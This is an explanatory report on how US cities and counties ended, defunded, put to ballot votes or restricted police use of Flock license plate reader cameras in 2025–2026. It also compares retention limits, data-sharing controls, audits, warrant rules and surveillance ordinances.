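In Columbus, Ohio, the council approved a Flock contract for the police on December 9, 2024, at the request of the mayor's administration. The contract would end unless the council passed new legislation to renew it. Columbus paused the cameras in September 2026 after an allegation that a police officer had misused them, and a second officer came under investigation later that month. In October a county sheriff's deputy was suspended for a month after an audit. On December 2 Council President Shannon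 Hardin announced that most members would not support a renewal and that the council would not take one up, Focal News reported.

Mayor Andrew Ginther agreed not to renew the contract but called the technology "very valuable." He wants an independent audit and "the right partner" before the city considers plate readers again.

The default in the contract therefore determines which side needs a majority. Opponents in Tompkins County needed one by a fixed date to prevent another term, while in Columbus the supporters needed one and didn't have it.

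A renewal date can also prompt a council to review the cameras closely. After its contract came up for renewal in the summer of 2026, Fort Wayne, Indiana, spent weeks on study and public comment, then voted 8 to 0 to stop using the readers, according to *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026).

### Taking away the money

In Dane County, Wisconsin, supervisors introduced a resolution to defund the license plate reader system on March 19, 2026, and sent it to two committees, according to Dane County's *Resolution Introduced to Remove Funding for Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). The board passed it 32 to 1 on April 16. The resolution cut $80,000 from the 2026 budget and barred any further spending on the system.

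The sheriff's office had given more than 140 agencies access to its records, including some in New York and Tennessee. According to Dane County (2026), Supervisor Chad Kemp, who wrote the resolution, objected that the office could not confirm that Flock and those agencies were using the records properly. He did not accuse local deputies of misuse.

The sheriff's subscription ran only until May 31, so the board could decline to buy another year without breaking a contract. Two weeks after the vote, the sheriff's office confirmed that it would comply, according to *Foes of AI Surveillance Get Wins in Wisconsin* (Sabino, 2026).

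The city council in Lafayette, Colorado, voted 5 to 1 in October 2026 to defund the city's license plate cameras in the 2027 budget after residents campaigned for their removal, according to the Institute for Justice. A council has to pass a budget every year, so opponents don't have to persuade anyone to schedule a special vote. But a cut in next year's budget doesn't by itself turn the cameras off this year, so residents who want them off sooner also have to ask for a pause.

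A council that cuts funding for a contract mid-term should also send formal notice of termination. Manvel, Texas, voted to do both at once, giving Flock 30 days' notice. Monroe's agreement requires the same notice period.

Defunding doesn't work if the council doesn't control the money. State law can also be an obstacle. Several Milwaukee council members told Sabino that a 2023 Wisconsin law interferes with their ability to forbid police from using Flock. One of them, Sharlen Moore, said the council had little say over how the police spend their budget.

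### Leaving mid-term

In September 2026 the council in Racine, Wisconsin, tied on whether to end its Flock contract, and Mayor Cory Mason cast the deciding vote to terminate it in 30 days (Hanson, 2026, *Racine mayor explains decision after vote to terminate Flock contract*). Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice, which suggests it had a general right to end its contract that Monroe and Bellevue lack. Fort Collins, Colorado, canceled its contract a year early.

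There is no good record of what most of these governments paid to end their contracts. Flock may have let some leave without enforcing the full term, since suing a city over a few cameras would be bad publicity. A council shouldn't rely on that. Before voting, it should ask its attorney what the city has already paid and would still owe.

Sometimes the council cannot terminate a contract itself. In August 2026 the council in Binghamton, New York, passed a resolution urging Mayor Jared Kraham to terminate the city's contracts. The council acknowledged in the resolution that only the mayor could do so, according to Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). Kraham had defended the cameras as vital to hundreds of investigations.

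Cameras can stay up after a city ends its contract. Verona, Wisconsin, ended its contract in November 2025, but Flock for months ignored the city's demands to take down the cameras, Sabino reported. The city eventually covered them with black plastic bags. Flock Safety's agreement with Monroe, like Bellevue's, sets no firm date for removal. If covering a camera with a bag counts as tampering with the equipment, Flock may terminate the contract immediately, but that is unlikely to deter a city that already wants to leave.

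Officials in two places said the contract itself was faulty. In August 2026 police in Auburn, Massachusetts, canceled theirs over a "contractual defect," and the mayor of Knox County, Tennessee, announced that the county's contract was invalid and that it would consider a total ban on plate readers. The Institute for Justice, which lists both cases, does not explain either defect. Common defects in local government contracts include an official signing without authority and a purchase skipping a required vote or bidding step.

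Courts often refuse to enforce a contract against a local government if it was not properly approved, so a city may be able to end such a contract without the usual notice or fees. Where cameras were installed without a vote, campaigners can check whether the signature and price complied with local purchasing rules, then look for an approval in the minutes. But a defect doesn't offer lasting protection, because officials who want the cameras can approve a new contract properly.

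### Los Angeles: a dispute over data

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) signed a three-year memorandum with Flock on July 23, 2023, according to a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026). The department used 138 Flock cameras. As the expiry date approached, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for the department's contracts and correspondence with Flock. That same month, Councilmember Ysabel Jurado called for a public review.

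On July 10, 2026, the LAPD Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, the audit that covered the false stolen-car alerts. The review recommended no new cameras or contracts until the department had stronger terms on data ownership, access and retention, according to Biometric Update. The LAPD announced around the same time that it would not renew.

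Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, said the sticking point was "who owns the data" and what happens to it after collection, The Record reported. Flock Safety's *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) had already stated that customers own and control their data. The two sides could still disagree, since under an agreement like Monroe's, the city owns its images but Flock keeps some discretion to disclose them.

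On July 14, less than a week after the announcement of the break, LAPD officials told the Board of Police Commissioners that they were renegotiating, Rogelberg (2026) reported. Flock had called the decision a pause all along. The department was still negotiating in early September, according to The Record.

Campaigners rejected the department's explanation. "This happened because the people organized," Grace Zhang of the coalition said, according to Knock LA. Pressure probably played a part, since the lawsuit and Jurado's motion came two months before the announcement. But the department also had specific objections to the contract from the audit, and its quick return to negotiations suggests that it wanted better terms more than it wanted to remove the cameras.

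The more durable result may be a rule that the commissioners adopted on July 14. Any new plate reader contract, with Flock or another company, now requires an opportunity for public input and a commission vote, according to Los Angeles Council District 13. This prevents the department from quietly switching vendors. But the commissioners are civilians appointed by the mayor, so the rule does not guarantee a vote by elected officials.

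Jurado also wanted public scrutiny of pilot programs and privately funded expansions, according to Los Angeles Council District 14. In January 2026, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) adopted a committee report on one such expansion, plate reader equipment that a police foundation was donating for the Wilshire area. The new rule would cover such a gift if the cameras came with a new contract, but perhaps not otherwise.

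### Policy made by purchasing

Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in her 2016 article *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* that local governments often make surveillance policy by buying equipment. Police use grants, often federal ones, to buy the technology before elected officials have seriously considered how it should be used.

Dane County fits this argument best. The sheriff first installed Flock cameras without the board's approval because a $68,750 grant paid for them, Sabino reported. The money came from Axon, then Flock's partner and now its competitor. The board gained control only when the county had to pay for the cameras itself. The sheriff's office has since ruled out seeking outside funding again.

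Tompkins County fits less well because its legislators questioned the vendor and debated the cameras before taking the state's money, so they knew what they were accepting. The grant still influenced their decision, since it made the cameras free to the county and made refusing them expensive. Texas's state grants raise the same problem on a larger scale.

Elsewhere, elected officials did vote on the original purchase. In October 2021 Riverside County's sheriff asked the supervisors to approve 260 cameras for up to $3.3 million over five years, without competitive bids. Columbus's council also approved its contract. These cases support only a weaker version of Crump's argument, that officials may vote on a price and a vendor without settling the rules for using the cameras. Most come from places where the cameras later became controversial, so they may make the usual purchasing process look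 worse than it is.

Councils have good reason to delegate most small purchases of police equipment, since they cannot debate every one. But Bellevue's $21,600 a year gave its police access to a national network, and the importance of that decision could not be judged by its price.

The same purchasing routines also gave opponents chances to intervene, including the renewal date in Tompkins County and the budget item in Lafayette. Those chances rarely led to a rule about future purchases. Dane County's board chair, Patrick Miles, said the vote was "about one company and its practices" and that supervisors were open to other vendors. El Paso's council went further in September 2026, voting unanimously to shut down the city's 150 cameras and to prohibit officials from deploying any more without its approval, according to the Institute for Justice.

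## Local ballot votes and election campaigns

On November 3, 2026, voters in League City, Texas, and York, Maine, voted against letting their police keep plate readers. No other American city had a question about Flock cameras on its midterm ballot, according to *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026).

### League City: an advisory vote with a promise attached

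League City, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people, had 55 Flock cameras. In early August, Mayor Nick Long proposed a referendum on the cameras, saying many residents wanted a say (Willis, 2026, *League City voters could soon decide future fate of Flock cameras*).

On August 11, the council voted 6 to 1 to put the question on the ballot, with Chad Tressler against, according to *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot* (Atkins, 2026). FOX 26's *League City Councilmembers unanimously vote to allow voters to decide on Flock* gives the vote as 7 to 0, but Atkins's account is more likely to be right because it names the dissenter.

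Residents had expected a direct say, but council members clarified during the meeting that the result would be advisory, leaving the decision to the council. Tom Crews, a council member running against Long for mayor, had asked whether the vote would bind the city. Long conceded it was "probably fair" to say that the change took some power away from voters, but said they could vote out officials who ignored a clear answer. An advisory vote also gave the city flexibility in handling its contract. Long expected to negotiate the cameras' removal with Flock and was willing to pay contractual costs if necessary.

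The final question was whether the police should keep using plate readers "at fixed locations on public roadways." It began with the words "As a nonbinding statement of voter preference."

On October 13 the council unanimously passed a second resolution, committing the city to cover or remove its cameras within 72 hours of the results being certified if voters said no. "There's no second vote needed," Long said. The council could still have repealed the resolution, so voters had no legal guarantee. But by making this political promise before anyone knew the result, the council made it much harder to explain away an unwelcome outcome.

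The unofficial count was 25,436 to 21,673 against the cameras, or 54% to 46%. Returns from the Harris County part of the city were still incomplete when Percival reported the figures. Spurs (2026) reported in *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras after voters reject Proposition A* that the city was moving to end the program the next day. Manney (2026) reported in *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered* that the mayor told staff to cover the cameras immediately, before the results were certified.

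More than 47,000 people answered the question, equal to nearly four in ten residents, including children. No council hearing or petition described so far involved nearly as many people. The vote was in effect a very large opinion poll, but it covered only midterm voters in one Texas suburb.

The wording of the ballot question limits what the result shows. The question covered every brand, so switching to Axon or Motorola would go against the vote just as keeping Flock would. But it applied only to fixed cameras on public roads, not to readers on patrol cars or cameras on private land. It also didn't mention the retention period or the more than 400 agencies that could see the city's records. Residents who would have accepted the cameras without outside sharing could only vote to keep the system or end it, and nobody knows how many of them voted "no".

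### York: a ban and a rule for next time

York, a coastal town in Maine, had only four cameras. Residents signed a petition for a ban, and after a public hearing the town's Select Board voted to put the ban on the ballot, according to Percival and The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*. People at the hearing worried about privacy and where the data went. Police argued that the cameras helped with criminal investigations and missing-person cases. The town covered the cameras while it waited for the vote, whereas League City kept its cameras running.

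Voters passed the measure, Article 5, which called for the town to decommission and remove its plate readers and required voter approval for any future installation of surveillance technology. Lipton (2026), in the EFF post *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, describes voters in the November elections as "overwhelmingly" against the devices, which overstates League City's 54% vote.

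York's approval rule may matter more than the removal of four cameras, because the police would have to persuade the voters. A surveillance ordinance like San Diego's gives the decision to elected officials, who can approve plate readers year after year. However, a broad reading of "surveillance technology" in York's rule could force a town-wide vote on fairly routine equipment.

York voters banned the cameras even though police there already worked under stricter rules than most. *Flock Cameras in Maine*, a guide from the company Cunningham Security, describes a policy dated May 2026 under which police kept records for 21 days, gave outside agencies no direct access and had to conduct monthly audits. Outside police had to supply case details and get a supervisor's approval. The vote is some evidence that tighter rules don't always satisfy opponents, although many voters may not have known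 about the policy.

### Getting a question on the ballot

League City's residents got to vote on plate readers because the mayor wanted them to. In Conroe, another city near Houston, the council voted 3 to 2 on August 13 against asking voters whether the city should stop using plate readers, according to ABC13's *Conroe City Council rejects proposal to let citizens decide on Flock camera use* (2026).

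An initiative lets residents propose an ordinance that their council is reluctant to pass. In the usual procedure, as the City of Austin explains it, residents write the ordinance and collect signatures, which the city clerk checks. If there are enough valid signatures, the council must either adopt the ordinance or call an election on it. However, initiative rights come from state law and city charters, and many American towns and counties don't have them. Residents there can only ask officials to hold a vote.

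Signature requirements vary widely. In Wilder, Idaho, where 65 people voted in the last city election, Tyler Cain needed only about 15 signatures for his initiative. It would ban plate readers, predictive policing and real-time facial recognition, and would require the city to keep its surveillance data on its own servers in Wilder. Cain said that a former mayor and the police chief had brought in the cameras without public comment or a council vote. The council was due to vote on the initiative on September 1, 2026. If the council rejected it, the question would go to voters in November 2027, according to KIVI-TV's *Wilder petition to ban license plate readers advances forcing city council vote*.

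In July, the city council of Huntington, West Virginia, voted 6 to 4 for a $2.1 million package of Flock plate readers, live video, audio detection and drones, after more than 50 people had spoken against it. The Huntington Community Action Group responded with a ballot initiative to prohibit mass surveillance systems and void the new contracts. The city charter requires signatures from 10% of registered voters, which the group put at about 2,700 people. The group aimed for 4,000 signatures, enough to qualify even if the city rejected nearly a third of them, as Kersey (2026) reported in *Huntington community organizers start ballot initiative to prohibit Flock cameras*.

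The group had to work out the procedure as it went, according to Matthew Lebo, an organizer. It asked the city for a template petition, but none existed, and the city's attorney didn't answer its letter.

Even a successful petition in Huntington would be slow. The council has 60 days to consider the ordinance, and if the council doesn't pass it unchanged, an election follows between 30 days and a year later. By comparison, Pflugerville's council ended its program within a month of the contract's expiry.

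Voiding a signed contract by ballot measure may also be harder than banning a technology. Courts in many states let initiatives make laws but not decide administrative matters, which can include a single purchase. Campaigners should have a lawyer review the draft before they collect signatures, since a court could throw out a badly written measure after months of canvassing.

The Huntington campaign may have had more effect outside the city. After the July meeting, leaders in nearby Barboursville and in Ironton, Ohio, publicly opposed Flock cameras, and St. Albans voted to reject them. Putnam County officials paused installing cameras they had already bought.

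An initiative can also be useful after the cameras are off. In Auburn, Maine, three Republican state legislators started a petition for a ban and planned to collect signatures at the city's polling places during the June election, according to *State legislators start petition to ban Flock cameras* (Davis, 2026). They needed 1,568 signatures and submitted more than 1,800. By then the city had left the cameras out of its budget, according to *Local efforts to ban Flock cameras gain steam* (Davis, 2026). But a future council could put the money back, and six of the camera poles were reportedly still standing at the end of July. If a ban passed, officials would have to repeal it before they could buy cameras again.

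The Texas cities of Kyle and Laredo plan to hold votes on plate readers in May 2027. In September, Kyle's council chose to keep its cameras, so Kyle's vote could show whether the public agrees with the council majority. In Colorado Springs, petitioners want an ordinance on the April municipal ballot that would stop the city from owning, leasing or operating plate readers of any brand. KRDO reports that the city's police use Axon readers, so a vote would show whether opposition extends beyond Flock.

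### Do voters know enough to decide?

Police can reasonably object that they know things voters don't. A detective knows which cases depended on a camera but can't discuss open cases. A resident whose stolen car never turns up won't find out whether a camera would have caught the thief. Mitchell Davis III, who heads the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, considers it "a huge mistake" for communities to give up plate readers when they could set guidelines and punish misuse.

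But League City's voters did hear the police case for the cameras. The department said the cameras had played a role in 305 criminal investigations over the past year, and Long cited the recovery of a missing 15-year-old. The department's figure works out to between five and six investigations per camera, somewhat below the rate of about eight implied by Flock's national figures. It doesn't show how many of the 305 cases police would have solved without the cameras. If the department could show that, it could have published the number without naming a suspect or revealing an open case.

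Council members usually have little more information than voters. They see the same totals and hear the same success stories, and most have no more access to investigative files. So the objection, if it holds, applies almost as much to a council vote as to a referendum. Council members have more time to ask questions, though, and can get some answers in private.

The decision depends on privacy as well as on how well the cameras work. "They definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns," Long told the council. Voters who agree with both points still have to weigh one against the other, and a police chief has no special expertise in how much privacy other people should give up. The stronger argument for leaving the decision to a council is that it can compromise by shortening the retention period, cutting off outside agencies or keeping a few cameras, while voters can only vote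 yes or no.

### Candidates in both parties

By September 2026, candidates for statewide office were also campaigning against the cameras. In the Associated Press report *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, Rankin (2026) found critics in both parties. In Pennsylvania's race for governor, the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro, said he would support a statewide ban, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, said the cameras "should be banned." James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, said they had "no place in Texas."

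In Wisconsin, both candidates for governor had to explain their records on license plate readers. David Crowley, the Democrat, promised strict accountability laws and pointed to an order limiting the cameras' use in Milwaukee County, where he was county executive. Republicans called him "Big Brother Crowley" and said he had long supported police surveillance. His opponent, Tom Tiffany, proposed pausing state funding and setting up a task force on privacy protections. Democrats posted a clip from April, about five months earlier, in which Tiffany said he didn't know what Flock cameras were.

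In a Michigan congressional race, the Democrat William Lawrence called license plate readers "the most un-American thing I can imagine." A spokesman for the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, replied that Barrett was co-sponsoring a bill to bar federal agencies from using them. Angie Nixon, a Democrat running for the Senate in Florida, sold T-shirts opposing them. President Trump said he liked the technology because police use it, which put him at odds with several Republican candidates.

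### Did the issue decide any race?

There is no good evidence that plate readers decided a contest between candidates. In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor wanted a ban, so voters had no reason to prefer either on this issue. The Wisconsin candidates differed more in their past records than in their views on whether the cameras needed limits.

The national result makes it even harder to tell how much the issue affected these races. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that by November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. With a swing that broad, a Democrat who attacked Flock and won might well have won without mentioning the company.

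In the local votes, by contrast, people answered a question about the cameras themselves, though some of the opposition may still have been to technology companies generally. On the same day, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Candidates and strategists told Rankin they saw the two issues as part of one backlash, and Cayce Myers, who teaches political communication at Virginia Tech, saw a "synergy" between the cameras and a wider discomfort with AI.

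Elections may have influenced officials more before the vote than after it. Rhode Island Governor Dan McKee, a Democrat, paused the installation of new cameras a few weeks before his September 9 primary, citing privacy and transparency. His challenger, Helena Foulkes, questioned the timing but agreed that the state needed to review how police were using the data.

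## Limits instead of removal: retention, sharing and approval rules

A council that keeps its plate readers can still limit how long police hold the records, who else may search them and for what purpose. Campaigners often negotiate such limits after losing a vote on removal. The ACLU opposes the cameras outright, but for cities that keep them it has drafted an ordinance, the *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), with much stricter terms than Flock's standard ones.

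The main options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a shorter retention period, limits on outside access, a list of permitted uses, a required reason for each search, independent audits and a warrant requirement. However, a very short retention period would make most of the others unnecessary.

### Retention: how much travel history remains

Suppose a driver passes a camera four times each workday while commuting and four times over the weekend, or 24 times a week. Once a month the driver also visits a clinic on a road with a camera. The table shows what police could find under four retention periods if they searched at a random moment. The second column assumes a town with about 60,000 recorded vehicles a month, like Bridgewater, Virginia.

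| Retention period | Records held by the town | Sightings of the driver | Chance of finding the clinic visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | about 4 | usually none | 1 in 14,400 |
| 48 hours | 4,000 | about 7 | 7% |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 24 | 23% |
| 30 days | 60,000 | about 103 | nearly certain |

New Hampshire's three-minute retention limit gives police time to compare a plate with a hot list but leaves almost no travel history to search. The ACLU's draft ordinance sets the limit at 48 hours, with exceptions for evidence and tolls. Flock's new seven-day default keeps about a quarter of the records a 30-day system holds. A weekly appointment appears only once in seven days of records, compared with four times in a month, so it is harder to recognize as a habit, though a daily commute is still obvious.

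Repeated searches can defeat a seven-day retention limit. An officer who looks up the same car every Monday and saves the results will have four weeks of its movements within a month. Retention limits also don't restrict hot list alerts, so even a three-minute limit would not by itself stop an officer from following someone live by adding their plate to a hot list.

Flock's seven-day default comes with a feature called Evidence Mode, which preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) calls the shorter default a possible step in the right direction, depending on what Evidence Mode keeps. The seven-day limit would still apply to most data if the feature saves only the records that police identify as evidence, but if it saves everything a search covers, one nationwide search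 could preserve the whole network's data. Nearly every search might trigger Evidence Mode, because Flock is also making case codes compulsory.

The contract has to match the council's decision, and Austin's did not. Under Flock Safety's 2025 terms, the retention period was the one on the customer's order form. A city can test the setting by searching for one of its own vehicles after the data should have been deleted, though this won't reveal backups or copies that officers have exported.

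Short retention hampers detectives when a crime comes to light late. Only a small share of searches reach back more than a week, but they may involve some of the most serious cases, such as a killing discovered two weeks later.

### Outside access

A city can switch off network searches, limit them to chosen agencies or, since August, block them by type of offense. In January 2026 the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) wrote to local leaders asking them to disable nationwide sharing and amend their contracts.

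The ACLU's draft ordinance would end direct searches by outsiders. Another agency would have to request records from one camera, or from an area of up to one square mile, covering no more than 48 hours. The agency would also have to be in the same state or within 25 miles, and promise not to share the records unless the law required it. Anyone else would need a warrant. Under these rules, the Texas officers who searched 83,000 cameras at once would have had to write to each city separately.

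Sharing limits fail when the software doesn't enforce them, as Mountain View and Pflugerville discovered. Agencies with permitted access may also not be bound by the local police department's data policies. According to the Institute for Justice, this was partly why the council in Hutto, Texas, gave up its cameras. A local officer can also run a search on behalf of an agency that has no access.

When a vendor causes the failure, the city may have little recourse. In March 2026 Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, reviewed a proposed Flock agreement covering plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) warned that the agreement would cap Flock's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The cap would apply even if a wrong setting opened the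 city's records to federal agencies.

The board asked for nine amendments. Under them, Flock would need the city's written consent before changing any feature that affected access or sharing, and it would pay penalties outside the cap for unauthorized access. The city could end the agreement with reasonable notice, without proving a breach. Flock could not transfer the agreement to a new owner without the city's consent, and when the agreement ended, it would have to certify that it had deleted the city's data, including anonymized copies.

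Terms like these would help a city enforce a sharing rule, but Flock has to accept them. The board pointed out that a city has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Once its officers depend on one company for cameras, drones and plate searches, its threat to leave is much less credible.

### Permitted uses and stated reasons

The ACLU's draft ordinance bans plate readers, with exceptions. Police could compare plates with motor vehicle records, certain state and federal lists, and numbers an officer enters for a particular investigation. The vehicle would have to be stolen, connected to a felony or a missing person, or registered to someone wanted on a felony warrant. Police could also look for unregistered, uninsured and uninspected vehicles, as long as they did not deliberately target people by race, ethnicity or income. The draft also allows toll collection, parking enforcement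 and access control at secured areas.

The list of permitted uses does not include civil immigration enforcement or most misdemeanors. Police therefore could not use the readers for minor shoplifting, which some suburbs consider a main reason to have them.

Departments can enforce limits on hot lists fairly well because they can unsubscribe from a list they shouldn't use. Searches of past records are harder to control because the software relies on whatever reason the officer types. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that Flock's keyword filter accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. The company's later menu of reasons also relies on what the officer enters.

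Case codes are somewhat better because someone can check them against the department's files. For criminal investigations, a 2026 Connecticut bill would require police to have reasonable suspicion of an offense and to record the factual basis for accessing the data along with any case number, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Both safeguards depend on someone reading the entries. An officer stalking a former partner could still invent a factual basis, but that would be easier to disprove than the word "investigation."

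### Audits by someone outside the police

Flock says departments identified more misuse after it introduced its tool for flagging abnormal searches. The ACLU replies that the total number of violators is unknown, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. It wants an independent evaluation.

An auditor can check a random sample of the log instead of reading every entry. Pflugerville's own police ran about 850 searches a month. If one in 100 had been improper, an auditor who compared a random 300 of them with case files would have had a better than 95% chance of including at least one improper search. Recognizing that search as improper would take more work, especially if the officer had entered the number of a real but unrelated case.

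This method does not work for searches by outside agencies, because a city cannot see those agencies' case files. A city that wants useful audits therefore has to cut outside access first.

Who conducts the audits also matters. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board recommended audits at least once a month, with results reported to the board. It also wanted the city manager, the city attorney and the council notified within 72 hours whenever any agency outside California gained access. Internal audits can work. In July 2025, one by Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP." But an outside auditor is more likely to question the department's own practices. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four local agencies and found that none had a plate reader policy meeting all of the state's requirements, and that Los Angeles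 had no plate reader policy at all.

Public reporting would let people other than official auditors check how police use the readers. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), written for state legislatures, keeps vehicle records private but makes audit logs public, with plates and vehicle details redacted. It also requires an annual count of hot list matches and of how many led to arrest and prosecution, which would be more informative than a list of success stories.

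### Warrants

A warrant requirement would make officers convince a judge before searching past records. Two Colorado state senators proposed one in a bill that also restricted data sharing, but they announced in April 2026 that the bill would not move forward that year, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which supported it. An Iowa bill, House File 2161, would require a warrant for a specific plate or vehicle once an image is 24 hours old, The Gazette reported. It would also require a county or city to pass an ordinance before anyone there could use plate readers.

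Police object that warrants take time, which is a valid concern in an abduction. A law can address this by exempting emergencies and live hot list alerts. For less urgent cases, the ACLU has proposed a two-step procedure for its state bill. An agency or a criminal defendant could have particular records preserved by submitting a sworn statement that names the camera or plate and the dates. If the requester did not then apply for a court order within seven days, the agency holding the records would have to destroy them.

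Judges grant most warrant applications, so the requirement might block few ordinary investigations. It would probably mainly affect searches that an officer could not justify under oath, including nearly all the stalking cases. However, this works only if the software refuses a search without a valid warrant, because officers who only have to type in a warrant number can make one up.

A city can order its own officers to get warrants, but it has limited power to punish those who don't. The ACLU's draft local law bars improperly obtained plate records from city courts and other city proceedings, but felony trials usually take place in state courts. The draft also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000, plus legal fees. The right to sue may help a stalking victim more than the ban on evidence, because the victim might never be a defendant in a case where a judge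 could exclude the records. Courts are separately considering whether the Constitution already requires a warrant.

### Surveillance ordinances and their record

A council needs authority over the cameras to set any of these limits. New Bedford's council voted unanimously on August 25, 2026, to ask for the city's 20 Flock cameras to be taken down or kept covered while officials worked out how to regulate them. But the police chief, whom the mayor appoints, had authority over the cameras, according to GBH's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026).

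A surveillance ordinance gives elected officials that authority in advance. The ACLU launched its model ordinance, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, in September 2016. Under the model, before police acquire a surveillance technology or use it in a new way, they must publish an impact report and a proposed use policy, and the council must hold a public hearing and approve the technology. Police then report every year on how they used it, and residents can sue over violations.

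More than 20 cities and counties, including Oakland and San Francisco, have adopted some version of a surveillance ordinance. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) lists Berkeley, Cambridge, Nashville and Seattle among them. Seattle's 2017 law was one of the first and strongest. It required a master list of surveillance technologies, as well as impact reports with input from community representatives.

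These laws have forced police to disclose a lot, but compliance has been uneven. Katell and colleagues found that Seattle staff who carried out the ordinance did not consider any of the city's surveillance tools algorithmic systems, even though several used machine learning to recognize characters or faces. The staff focused on the data each tool collected. A review of plate readers that took this approach could miss searches by vehicle description or maps of a car's routine, which added software makes possible using the same pictures.

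New York City's 2020 law requires the police to publish policies for their surveillance tools but does not require council approval. In 2022, the department's inspector general found that police had grouped several technologies under single policies, making it harder for the public to learn about each one. San Francisco voters loosened their ordinance in March 2024 to let police try a new technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval. The ordinance also did not keep police in other states out of the city's plate records.

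Berkeley's 2018 ordinance requires police to prepare a report on each technology they want. In 2026, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board found that none of the reports disclosed important terms in the Flock agreement, including the liability cap and Flock's perpetual right to use anonymized data. The board had received the agreement less than 27 hours before its meeting. The police had also submitted each program separately. As far as the board knew, nobody had assessed a combined system that could identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby video and send a drone after it.

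Even so, the ordinance gave an outside body a reason to read the agreement before the council voted, which happens in few towns with plate readers. Berkeley's experience suggests that an ordinance should require police to submit the full contract with the report, well before any meeting.

An approval requirement doesn't guarantee any particular decision. Oakland's council approved its Flock contract 7 to 1 after negotiating significant amendments, and San Diego's council repeatedly approved its cameras before ending the program. The requirement helps campaigners by ensuring a public vote on each new system, whatever the brand.

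The backlash has renewed interest in these laws. When Dartmouth, Massachusetts, ended its Flock program, residents asked for an approval rule covering future technology, according to The New Bedford Light's *Acushnet suspends, Dartmouth ends Flock programs amid controversy*. One suggested the ACLU model. Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026) reported that Quincy's council approved an ordinance in November giving councilors more oversight of surveillance technology.

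### Approval rules and outright bans

El Paso's rule from September 2026 is narrower and requires only that the council approve any future cameras. This prevents the police from starting a free trial on their own, as Newport's police did. But a future council could approve new cameras by an ordinary vote, without the impact report or use policy that a full surveillance ordinance would require.

The city council of Sedona, Arizona, had good reason to go further when it ended its contract for plate readers and banned them in September 2025. In June the local newspaper had revealed that police installed the readers without direction from the council. Mayor Scott Jablow then asked an acting police chief to find positive news stories "to help support the public narrative," according to Red Rock News' *Sedona City Council tells staff to get Flock out of town*. Bolivar, Missouri, also ended its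 contract and banned plate readers, by a unanimous vote in August 2026, according to the Institute for Justice.

Wellfleet, Massachusetts, banned Flock cameras before it had any. Residents passed the ban almost unanimously at town meeting, where they vote directly on local laws (Geist, 2026, *Wellfleet voters banned Flock cameras before they ever came to town*). This may be the easiest time to pass a ban, since a town has no contract to break and no police department defending cameras it already uses.

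In New Bedford, a plan to regulate the cameras turned into a ban within three months. The chief had switched the cameras off in August after an officer allegedly used them to track a former partner, and in September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Councilor Shane Burgo did not want a permanent ban and hoped for "tangible" regulation in the coming months, according to Lennon's *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (2026). *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026) reported that in November the council voted 8 to 3 to override Mayor Jon Mitchell's veto of a ban on the city's use of Flock readers. Mitchell called the ban "throwing the baby out with the bathwater." The contract had already expired by the time of the vote.

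Most Flock cameras on Cape Cod and the nearby islands were gone by the end of September 2026, but other companies' plate readers were still in place (Geist, 2026, *Flock cameras removed from Cape and Islands, but other cameras remain*). A ban therefore needs to cover the technology, with a definition like the ACLU's, which includes any software that turns images of plates into computer-readable data.

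A city's ban also generally covers only the city's own agencies. According to the Institute for Justice, other municipalities' cameras remained within Asheville's city limits after the city canceled its Flock contract.

### Enough for Dunwoody, too little for Barnstable

Dunwoody, Georgia, has used Flock cameras since 2019. According to Lee, its council twice delayed renewing the contract over concerns about security, privacy and Flock employees' access to private cameras, then approved it after negotiating more safeguards. Mayor Lynn Deutsch said that 85% of the city's crime happened in its commercial core and that the city had lost stores and hundreds of jobs to shoplifting. The council believed the cameras helped with a local problem, and its objections were specific enough to negotiate over.

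Houghton (2026) reported in *Calls intensify in Barnstable to take down Flock cameras* that calls to remove the cameras in Barnstable, Massachusetts, were growing by August 20, 2026, and that town councilors were considering a motion to suspend them and possibly end the contract. Flock had announced its shorter default retention period and new sharing controls a week earlier. In September the council voted 7 to 3 to terminate the contract because new safeguards still "fell short," according to the Institute for Justice, which does not specify what was missing.

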